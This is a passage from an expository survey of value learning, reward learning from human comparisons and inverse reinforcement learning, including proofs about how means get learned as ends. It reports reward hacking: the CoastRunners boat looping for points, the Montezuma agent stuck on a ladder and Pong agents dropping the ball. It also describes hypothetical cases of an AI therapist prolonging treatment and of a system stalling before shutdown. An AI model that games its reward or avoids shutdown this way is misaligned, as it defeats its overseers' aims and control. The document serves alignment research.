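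The arrow records that the soup changes which wine is better. It looks like a means-ends link but isn't one, because nobody orders fish soup to bring about white wine, or the reverse.

A CP-net can also leave out a means-ends link that exists. Suppose that Miriam, from the previous section, hates needles but gets vaccinated to avoid the flu. Her CP-net has one box for flu and one for vaccination. She prefers no flu to flu whether or not she is vaccinated. She also prefers being unvaccinated when the flu outcome is held fixed, because that removes her only reason for the vaccine. Neither preference depends on the other box, so the net has no arrow between them and ranks being vaccinated as worse. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately set aside uncertainty about what actions lead to, so a user of the net would have to separately supply her belief that the vaccine helps prevent flu.

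### Learning one function per value

Some recent value-learning research uses the additive form directly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a list of named values and learns in two stages. The first stage learns a function for each value that measures how well a course of action serves that value. The second learns how an individual agent combines those measurements, assuming a weighted sum with no negative weights.

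They illustrate this with a driver who has two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change what "twice as important" means.

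In the first stage, the program receives pairs of action sequences, each with a number for how much better one sequence serves a given value than the other. It then fits a reward function for that value with the same exponential formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips. In the second stage, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to find an agent's weights.

Both experiments used simulated agents whose true rewards and weights the researchers had set. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many people as possible whatever the consequences. The program recovered the weights almost exactly. For an agent with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601. The learned functions also matched the agent's true preference in over 99 per cent of test comparisons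 between randomly chosen action sequences.

The second experiment used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned agents drove the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but the learned weights were sometimes wrong. One original agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the learned weights were about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between values. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights explain the same driving equally well. For this agent, agreement on the test comparisons fell to 95 per cent, which is still high, even though the learned weights wrongly included sustainability.

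Neither experiment tested values that are linked as means and end. The method includes a world model, the known probabilities of each action's outcomes, so it could represent the causal part of such a link. The correct weight for a value that is purely a means would be zero, and the second stage could find it because it fits the weights to behaviour rather than to stated importance. That makes double counting less likely than on an analyst's score sheet. But the program doesn't check whether one listed value serves another, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the structure "flat".

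If a means and its end always occur together in the observed behaviour, the program should face the same ambiguity as on the Shanghai roads. For example, suppose a firefighter cares only about saving lives, but the program's list of values also includes containing fires. In every observed building, containing the fire saves one life, so weights of 0 for containment and 1 for lives fit the behaviour as well as weights of 0.5 for each. Later the firefighter must choose between containing a fire in an empty building and searching the house next door, with a 0.4 chance of saving someone. By the firefighter's values, the search is worth 0.4 and containing the fire is worth nothing. With equal weights, the search is worth 0.2 and containing the fire is worth 0.5, so the program would send the firefighter into the empty building.

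## Proofs about recovering ends from choices

The firefighter's program chose the empty building because two sets of weights fitted everything it had observed. Observing more buildings of the same kind would not have helped, because both sets would still have fitted. Researchers have proved that this kind of ambiguity is normal when a program infers rewards from behaviour, and have identified which parts of it do harm.

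### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized the set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state, no other action leads to a higher total reward than the observed one. A reward function that is zero everywhere belongs to the set for any observed policy, because all policies then do equally well.

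More plausible candidates disagree about ends. Consider again the person who picks up a key, goes to a door and enters a room. Suppose that fetching the key takes a small detour, and that the person could walk away at any point and earn nothing more. An observer who sees only the completed walk cannot choose between these reward functions:

| What the person cares about | Taking the key | Reaching the door | Entering the room |
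|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mostly the key | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| All three about equally | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three make the whole walk the best policy, but they make different predictions once someone leaves the door unlocked. A person who cares only about the room would then skip the detour, but a person who cares mostly about the key would still fetch it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between stretches of behaviour, cannot uniquely determine the reward function, even in unlimited amounts. It also analyses how much the remaining ambiguity matters for different uses of the reward function. Any of the three reward functions in the table will do for a robot that only has to repeat the walk through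 a locked door, but the choice between them matters if the robot is in a house where people sometimes leave the door open.

### Payments that an agent has to give back

Some of the ambiguity has an exact formula. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the best policies as they were. They were interested in reward shaping, where a designer gives a program extra reward for progress so that it learns faster. The notes *Inverse RL* write the permitted addition, for a step from state s to state s′, as

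F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor (β in the earlier Bellman equation). Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number.

A designer who wants a program to fetch a key might reward it with 5 points whenever it picks the key up. The program could then collect more points by repeatedly putting the key down and picking it up again. Using a potential of 5 for holding the key and 0 for not holding it removes this incentive. Without discounting, picking up the key adds 5 points and putting it down subtracts 5, so the total is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, picking it up adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Putting it down one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the total is again zero.

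The same cancellation happens on any path. The potential of each state along the way is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. On an endless discounted path, only the starting state's potential remains, with a minus sign. That amount is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives the converse, that any other addition to the reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, just as rescaling utilities this way doesn't change the best choice. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published the first half of the result in 1975, and the proof of the converse needs an assumption about the environment's transitions.

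A potential can therefore reward an agent for reaching a means without making the means an end, because the agent loses that reward when it moves on. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its estimates of future reward. The potential acts like an initial belief about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

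Some of the ambiguity is therefore permanent but harmless, since an observer cannot discover Φ by watching someone behave optimally with a fixed discount factor and does not need to. By contrast, under the reward function that gives a reward of 8 for taking the key, a person who took the key and walked away would keep the 8, so the key is an end for them.

### Evidence that separates means from ends

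Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the same person's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the harmful ambiguity. Their result applies to people who take better actions more often but not always.

An example with invented numbers shows why patience matters. Someone can take either the key or an immediate reward of 4. If they want the key only to get into the room, holding it has a state value of 8.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, so they take the key. With a discount factor of 0.5, its state value is only 2.5, so they take the reward. Someone who found the key itself worth 8.1 would choose it in both cases.

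Making a person less patient is hard, but a program can often observe them in different surroundings, such as when the door is unlocked. This removes the key's purpose without changing the key itself. The same test distinguished Omar's coffee from Dana's.

All these results require an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of this relationship, which is too complex for a simple model to capture fully. Preference-based learning has the same difficulty, because a program that learns from choices between clips has to assume what people look for in a clip.

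### Three models of choice between clips

Researchers have proposed three scores for a clip that starts in state s_0 and ends in state s_T:

- Partial return: the sum of r(s_t, a_t) over the steps of the clip.
- Optimal advantage: the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) over the steps.
- Bootstrapped return: the sum of r(s_t, a_t) over the steps, plus V(s_T).

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q − V is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. In each model, the scores go into the exponential formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

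Marklund and Van Roy compare the models using the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. The numbers here are invented to fit their example. The robot stands in the second cell of a row of six, with the treasure in the sixth. Each step has a reward of −1 and the treasure has a reward of 10, so a cell n steps away has a state value of 10 − n. In one clip the robot takes one step left, to the end of the row, and in the other it takes two steps right. Some people think the left end is a dead end, while others think the row wraps round, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

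| Model | The person's belief | Left clip | Right clip | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Either | −1 | −2 | Left |
| Optimal advantage | Dead end | −2 | 0 | Right |
| Optimal advantage | Wraps round | 0 | −2 | Left |
| Bootstrapped return | Dead end | 4 | 6 | Right |
| Bootstrapped return | Wraps round | 8 | 6 | Left |

The partial return model predicts that people prefer the shorter clip even if they think it leads away from the treasure, because the model doesn't include beliefs about what happens next. The other two models include those beliefs, and here they predict the same choices as each other because both clips start in the same cell and nothing happens by chance.

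Optimal advantage and bootstrapped return differ when luck is involved, because optimal advantage rates the decision and bootstrapped return rates the outcome. If the robot takes a sensible risk and loses, the optimal advantage of its action is still zero, since no better action was available, but its bootstrapped return is low because the clip ends badly.

The models also differ in what information a learner needs. To recover rewards from optimal advantages, a learner needs the person's beliefs about the environment. In practice, it uses its own world model, on the assumption that the person shares it. The bootstrapped return represents the person's expectations with a separate term, V, which need not be accurate.

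In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue for the optimal advantage, citing their earlier finding that it fits a dataset of human preferences better than partial return does. They add that it doesn't describe everyone's choices. Marklund and Van Roy support the bootstrapped return with a theorem and a simulation, but no data from people.

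### The Alignment Theorem

People can compare short clips, but a reward function has to rank policies by their long-run outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem uses two axioms to connect preferences between clips with preferences between gambles over endless futures.

The reward representation axiom requires that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between those gambles, so that the person prefers whichever has the higher expected total. (For endless futures, the exact definition compares discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1.)

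Under the alignment axiom, a person imagines what happens after a clip ends according to some policy and some transition probabilities. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that begins with that clip and continues as they imagine. The imagined continuation can be wrong about the world, but its long-run frequency of each state must not depend on the starting state.

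If both axioms hold, then:

1. Some pair of functions, r and V, gives bootstrapped returns that match all the person's preferences between clips.
2. For every pair that does so, r ranks the gambles over endless futures as the person does.

The second part matters most for value learning because it means that a program that finds any r and V that fit the person's choices has found a reward function for their ends, even if the person is badly mistaken about how to achieve them.

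This is possible because the person's beliefs change r only by a constant. In the proof, r is the person's reward minus the average reward they expect in the long run. Someone with false beliefs may expect the wrong average, but subtracting the same number from every state's reward does not change how endless futures compare. Their beliefs otherwise affect only V.

Comparing clips with the same ending shows intuitively how choices can reveal r. Suppose two clips show equally long routes to the same gate, and one crosses a flower bed. Whatever the person thinks lies beyond the gate adds the same V to both scores, so their choice can only reflect what they think of trampling flowers.

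The alignment axiom seems to exclude someone who ignores the future and judges clips by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy include this person by adding to the environment an imaginary state after which nothing of value happens. The person acts as if every clip led to that state.

Clips have an advantage over the behaviour used in inverse reinforcement learning because they show outcomes. When Ben takes the can of anchovies, his choice does not show whether he got what he wanted. If a clip ended with him opening the can, a judge who knew his aim could take the result into account. But the theorem assumes that the judge sees everything in the clip that matters to them, and that watching it does not change their beliefs about how the world works.

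The theorem also recovers ends but not complete means-ends links. A state with a low r and a high V is valuable as a means, but V does not show what the state is a means to. Holding a key could have the same V whether the key opens a room or a safe. A system would also need a world model to tell which one the key opens.

### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong model

Marklund and Van Roy also asked which learners would learn a reward function that matches the person's preferences if they had unlimited data but assumed the wrong model of choice. Where the table has two answers separated by a slash, the first applies if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct, and the second if they are wrong. For people who choose by optimal advantage, the comparison assumes that the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

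| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By optimal advantage | Yes / no | Yes / no | Yes / no |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner can safely assume that people use the bootstrapped return even if they really use partial return, because it can fit their choices by setting V to zero everywhere. It is not safe to assume partial return when people use the bootstrapped return. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, one clip shows an action with a reward of 0 and ends in a state with V = 1, and another shows an action with a reward of 0.5 and ends in a state with V = −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the person usually prefers the first clip, even though its action has the lower reward. A learner that assumes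 partial return and sees this pair often enough will conclude that the first action has the higher reward. What it learns therefore depends on which pairs it shows people, even if their expectations are accurate.

A learner that assumes people judge by optimal advantage can fail when they judge only by immediate reward. Marklund and Van Roy describe a good state, where staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, and a bad state, where every action gives a reward of −1. People who see one-step clips and judge by partial return will slightly prefer leaving the good state. The learner infers that leaving is best in the long run, so the agent moves to the bad state.

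No learner in the table correctly handles people who choose by optimal advantage and have false beliefs. In the treasure example, such a person would give a perfect score to walking into the left wall, because they expect the robot to come out on the other side. All three learners then infer that walking into the wall is good in some way. So the bootstrapped return separates ends from beliefs only if people judge clips by what happened in them and what they expect next. If Knox and colleagues are right that people often rate the decision instead, the Alignment Theorem does not guarantee that a learner will separate those people's ends from their false beliefs.

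### State value learned as reward

The most widely used combination is a learner that assumes partial return. If people actually choose by bootstrapped return, some of their expectations about the future end up in the reward function. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and define it as follows. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with state value V if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − d) × r + d × V

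for some positive c, some number k and some d above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only change the scale and the zero point, which does not affect preferences between policies. The number d is the degree of conflation. If d is 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts reward to one part state value, and if it is 1, the learned reward is simply the state value. The definition leaves out cases where r and V already rank everything alike.

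Some would expect conflation to be fairly harmless, since it rewards an agent for being in states that people consider promising. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small environment to show that it can be disastrous. It has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. Choosing "move" leads to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- The means has a reward of −1. Choosing "move" leads to the end.
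- The end has a large reward, M. From there the agent returns to the common state.

The agent can also choose "stay" in the common state or at the means, and remain there for any number of steps. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

The following figures are calculated from the paper's formulas, with M = 200 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each cycle averages 102 steps and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step. An agent that stops at the means earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

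The process never ends and has no discounting, so total future reward would be infinite. A state's value is therefore defined as how much more reward it leads to than the average would bring. Relative to the common state, this value is about 195.1 at the means and 198.0 at the end. The means is worth almost as much as the end because an agent at the means has already waited the 100 steps.

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the means | Learned reward at the end | Learned reward per step from cycling | Learned reward per step from staying at the means | True reward per step the agent earns |
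|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 200 | 1.95 | −1 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 199.98 | 1.97 | 0.96 | 1.95 |
| 0.02 | 2.92 | 199.96 | 1.99 | 2.92 | −1 |
| 1 | 195.10 | 198.05 | 3.85 | 195.10 | −1 |

The switch comes at a degree of about 0.015. The agent can spend all of its time at the means but less than 1 per cent of it at the end, so a small reward at every step adds up to more than a large one once in 102 steps. Yet at a degree of 0.02, the learned reward at the end is still 68 times as high as at the means, and anyone who inspected the numbers would probably conclude that the program had learned what the person wants.

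Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. If the degree of conflation stays above some positive number d, however small, an agent maximizing the learned reward will earn −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses an ε below d/3 and an M above 9/d². For a d of 0.1, ε must be below 0.033 and M above 900. These limits are more extreme than necessary, since in the table a much smaller degree of conflation already causes this failure with an M of only 200.

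Their second theorem shows how a standard learner can completely conflate means and ends. People compare pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state and end in different ones, and they choose by bootstrapped return. The starting reward cancels, so only the difference in V between the two end states affects the choice. The learner assumes people choose by partial return, so it can fit the choices only by giving the two end states rewards that differ by the same amount. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals V plus a constant in the limit of unlimited data.

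In the three-state environment, a person at the means would prefer moving on to staying about 95 per cent of the time, because V is about 3 higher at the end. The preference is not overwhelming because staying only delays the end by one step. The learner concludes that the end is only slightly more rewarding than the means. When the same person compares reaching the means with remaining in the common state, the difference in V is 195, which makes the choice practically certain. From a real dataset, the learner could infer that this gap is large, but not that it is 195, so the exact match holds only in the idealized limit.

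A third theorem combines the two results. If a learner acquires its reward function in this way from a person with accurate expectations, the agent earns −1 whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01, and about 2.33 when ε is 0.5 and the agent waits only two steps on average. So with complete conflation, the agent can earn −1 even when the end is neither very rewarding nor hard to reach.

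### How far the three-state result extends

Marklund and colleagues proved severe misalignment only for this small environment. They expect similar misalignment in environments that have both high-reward states that an agent cannot visit often and states with a high state value but a reward well below average that it can visit as often as it likes.

One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist washing their hands or checking a lock, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapists' transcripts would probably reward getting the patient to resist briefly, since that is a step towards recovery. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for years. The provider would notice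 and fix this, but the AI might then settle on some other means.

In another case, a person's end is for a system to shut down, so each step towards shutdown has a high state value. A system whose reward function includes that value could get more reward by taking preparatory steps forever than by completing the shutdown. The system would stay on because it had learned the steps towards shutdown as ends, whereas the usual argument is that AI systems will avoid shutdown because staying on helps with most goals.

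These cases also lie outside the formal definition. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and state value in the same proportion everywhere. Their second theorem covers only one-step comparisons. They say that longer clips lead to some blend of reward and state value, and to severe misalignment, but they give no theorem for that case. Atari agents that stop at a means suggest that the problem can occur even when the definition is not met exactly.

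### Why the optimal advantage is a safer reward

Knox and colleagues studied what happens when people choose between clips by optimal advantage but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. What the learner takes to be the reward is then an approximation of the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues proved that an agent given the exact optimal advantage as its reward has the same best policies as it would under the original reward.

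In every state, the best actions have an optimal advantage of 0, and all other actions have a negative advantage. A policy's total therefore can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the policy takes a best action every time. Marklund and Van Roy proved a similar result for advantages measured against any fixed policy, not just the best one.

State value and optimal advantage both contain expectations about the future, but optimal advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. If the agent stays at the means in the three-state environment, it receives 195.1 at every step when state value is the reward. Optimal advantage also includes 195.1 for the state where the agent ends up, but subtracts 195.1 for the state where it was. This leaves the penalty of 1 and the average reward of 1.95 that the agent gives up by waiting, so the reward for staying is about −2.95 per step. The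 reward for moving on is 0, so the agent moves on.

This is the shaping theorem again, with state value as the potential. Adding γV(s′) − V(s) to the true reward and averaging over next states gives exactly Q(s, a) − V(s). *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for shaping in general, between rewarding the current level of the potential Φ and rewarding an improvement in it. An agent can collect the first kind of reward, but not the second, by staying in a state that is only a means.

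A learned approximation is less safe than the exact function. If all the clips are equally long, adding the same number to every step's reward changes the scores of both clips in a pair by the same amount, so the number cannot be inferred from the choices. The number can still matter if the task has an ending. Suppose wandering has an optimal advantage of −1 per step, but all the learned numbers are 2 too high. Wandering then gives a reward of 1 per step forever, while finishing the task stops the rewards. Knox and colleagues conclude that designers should be wary of using a learned advantage as a reward, and that it is simpler to take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state without adding up anything over time.

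They argue that language-model training already works this way, because it scores each answer without regard to later turns. This is the right way to use an optimal advantage, but it would be a strange way to use a reward, which should add up over a conversation. It also prevents a model from collecting a score repeatedly for the same means. Before training a model on total scores over whole conversations, a designer would have to find out whether the scores were rewards, advantages or state values.

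Even the exact optimal advantage is harmless as a reward only while the facts stay the same, because it was computed from the old world model's probabilities. When the door is locked, going straight to it without the key loses the whole 10 for the room, so the optimal advantage of that action is about −10. If someone then leaves the door unlocked, an agent that still uses the old numbers as its reward will keep fetching the key.

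## Experiments with learning agents

Since at least 1998, agents rewarded for a means have been found to keep pursuing it without reaching the end. In the earliest cases a person wrote the reward function by hand, so it was easy to see what it rewarded. When an agent learns its reward function from comparisons between clips of behavior, it also matters who made the comparisons. Many experiments replace the human judge with a program that looks up the true reward in each clip and prefers the clip with more. The program's answers depend only on the reward within the clips, so they can't reflect expectations about what happens afterward.

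### Rewards written by hand

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the program earned reward for getting closer to the goal rather than reaching it. It learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely without reaching the goal.

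The program can gain points by circling if it earns more for getting closer to the goal than it loses for moving away. Suppose it earns 1 point for each metre closer and loses nothing for moving away. A lap that takes the bicycle 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back earns 30 points, and the program can repeat the lap indefinitely. If it lost 1 point for each metre it moved away, the lap would earn nothing overall. This is the remedy from the shaping theorem, with closeness to the goal as the potential.

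OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. An agent trained on these points found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

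DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. But hitting a target only indicates that a boat is following the course and does not itself bring the boat closer to the finish, so the score is a proxy for progress and not, strictly, a reward for a means. OpenAI used the game's own score, assuming that it reflected the aim of finishing, and did not add the targets to guide the agent.

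### Anticipated reward from a judge that cannot anticipate

The best-known sign that learned reward functions assign reward to means comes from Christiano and colleagues' experiments with eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 comparisons from a person, their agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the method gave "positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". Rewarding a means can help an agent learn because the agent gets a signal before it reaches the end.

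Marklund and Van Roy cite this result as a sign that people's choices depend on the future they expect. The result is weak evidence for this, because the judge in the 1,400-comparison runs was a program that counted only the reward inside each clip. If Christiano and colleagues' explanation is right, the anticipated reward must have entered the learned reward in some other way.

A learned reward function can reward a means even if the judge cares only about ends and makes no mistakes. One likely cause is the fitting process. The network has to match the total reward for each clip, and the total does not show which moment earned it. Suppose a robot crouches and then leaps, and the true reward is 0 for the crouch and 4 for the leap. A reward function that gives 2 to each fits every clip containing both as well as the true one does. Only clips that include one without the other could correct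 the error.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the same method to nine computer games and added recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then practised for 50 million steps while a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model normally kept learning while the agent practised, so new comparisons could correct it.

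Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models from successful runs by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model. The frozen model's predicted reward kept rising while the game score plummeted.

Ibarz and colleagues show what the agent did in Montezuma's Revenge only in a linked video, which Marklund and colleagues describe. To complete the level, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The predicted reward was high as it moved up the ladder, which suggests that the reward model was rewarding a means. As Marklund and colleagues point out, the game resembles their three-state environment. The agent can reach the end only once, because completing the level ends the game, but it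 can stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

The judge was probably a program here too, because the frozen models came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues did several runs per game only with the simulated judge. So the ladder example shows what an agent can do with a reward for a means, but it is not good evidence that the reward came from a person's expectations.

Ibarz and colleagues' paper offers other possible causes. They found that their models matched the true reward less closely over short intervals, and that agents could exploit the imprecise timing. In some runs, they also automatically added comparisons between clips of the expert and clips of the agent from when it had only imitated the recordings. They always marked the expert's clip as better, whatever happened in either. A clip of the expert climbing the ladder to get the key would therefore be marked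 as better even if it ended before the expert reached the key. If the frozen model came from one of those runs, these comparisons could directly explain why it rewarded climbing.

They also point out that comparisons reveal little about the size of rewards. Their simulated judge gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100. A reward model might therefore correctly learn that the key is better than the ladder without learning how much better. In the three-state environment, a small error in the ratio between rewards was enough to keep the agent at the means.

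In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the reward model gave reward for almost catching the suspect, which resembles a catch but isn't a step towards one. They treat this as a separate fault.

### What happened with human judges

An experiment with human judges gave some of the clearest evidence that rewarding a means can help an agent learn. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that moves at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers that overtaking earns reward. Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their choices did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward.

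The researchers also taught an agent in the same game to drive level with the other cars, using about 1,300 of their own comparisons. Drawing level is a means in the first task and the end in this one, but a clip of a car drawing level could win a comparison in either task.

Human judges did less well for Ibarz and colleagues. Their contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In most games, the agents did about as well as with the simulated judge, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong they did clearly worse. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the game scores and found several ways in which the contractors had rewarded or punished something other than scoring:

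- In Pong and Breakout, they gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. Under the learned reward function, it sometimes paid to drop the ball, because the game then restarted with an easy hit.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score doesn't do. The agent became passive.
- They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

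Pong is better evidence of a means learned as an end than the ladder is, because real people supplied the comparisons and hitting the ball is a means to scoring. The instruction to judge only visible outcomes may have made the problem worse, since a hit is often the only outcome in a 1.7-second clip. The evidence is still thin, because there was only one run with human judges for each game and number of comparisons, and the contractors gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues blame these errors for part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge.

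### Whether more feedback fixes the problem

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, the judge saw clips of the new behaviour and rated them lower. Christiano and colleagues also recommend collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected simulated comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly.

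This remedy works when the reward model is wrong about what the judge prefers, but it should work less well when the judge's preferences cause the error. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human contractors kept supplying comparisons about every six hours during training, yet the reward models for Pong and Breakout still gave too much reward for hitting the ball. This is to be expected from Marklund and colleagues' second theorem, because the conflation it describes remains even with unlimited comparisons.

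A judge who noticed the agent dropping the ball could start penalizing it. That would close one loophole, but the judge would have to recognize each new one in clips shorter than two seconds.

### What people's feedback expresses

To learn people's ends from their answers, a system has to know what the answers refer to. According to Marklund and colleagues, *Teaching with rewards and punishments* (Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil, 2015) found that people often base feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one available, not on how rewarding its immediate result is. A learner that treats this feedback as reward can end up with a reason to stay in states that bring no true reward. The same four researchers wrote a 2019 paper on this idea, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

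A learner can go wrong by maximizing the total feedback it gets from a trainer. In an invented example, a trainer wants a dog to walk to a door. The trainer says "good" when the dog steps forward, which counts as 1, and mildly disapproves when it steps back, which counts as −0.5. One step forward and one step back then earn 0.5 in total, so a dog that maximized the total would shuffle back and forth in front of the door. The trainer meant only that stepping forward was the right move. The exact optimal advantage would not reward shuffling, because it scores the right move 0 instead of 1.

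In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected people's comparisons between clips from a grid world. Optimal advantage predicted their choices better than partial return did. Reward functions learned on the assumption that people choose by optimal advantage also led to policies that matched human preferences better.

One illustration is a car moving fast near a brick wall. The following numbers are invented to fit it, and the third clip is an addition to the original. A crash has a penalty of 100 and a scrape has a penalty of 5.

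| Clip | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives from safety to the point where a crash is unavoidable | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Escapes a likely crash with an unavoidable scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Scrapes the wall for no reason and drives on safely | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The partial return model ranks the first clip highest of the three because the car hasn't hit anything yet. Few people would choose that clip, and the other two models rank it last. A dataset with many pairs of this kind would be strong evidence against the partial return model.

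It would be much weaker evidence of whether people judge by optimal advantage or bootstrapped return. Optimal advantage ignores luck, but it also accounts for how good the situation was at the start, which is why it alone ranks the second clip above the third. Knox and colleagues used a task in which nothing happened by chance, so their human data cannot show whether people forgive bad luck.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If so, a designer could ask people for the kind of judgement the learner assumes. The wording of such a request would need testing, as the example of the contractors who watched Pong shows.

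### Loops in a learned advantage

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues tested what happens when an agent treats an imperfectly learned advantage as a reward. They used simulated judges, who chose by optimal advantage, and small, randomly generated grid worlds. For each set of learned advantages, they compared an agent that took the action with the highest advantage in each state with one that treated the advantages as rewards and maximized their total.

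They predicted that differences between the two would depend on loops, which are sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total reward, the agent that adds up rewards will repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, that agent will always finish, even in a world where carrying on would be better. The bicycle's lap and the boat's lap are both loops, and staying on the top rung is a loop of one step.

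The test covered 1,080 runs, which combined 90 worlds with training sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, clips of one or two steps, and judges who either always chose the higher-scoring clip or sometimes deviated from this. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, about 7 per cent. In 73 of those, the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better, and in the other two both agents were close to the best possible performance. Loops therefore explain those differences well, but Knox and colleagues seem to have formed the hypothesis while studying the same 90 worlds, so this was not an independent test.

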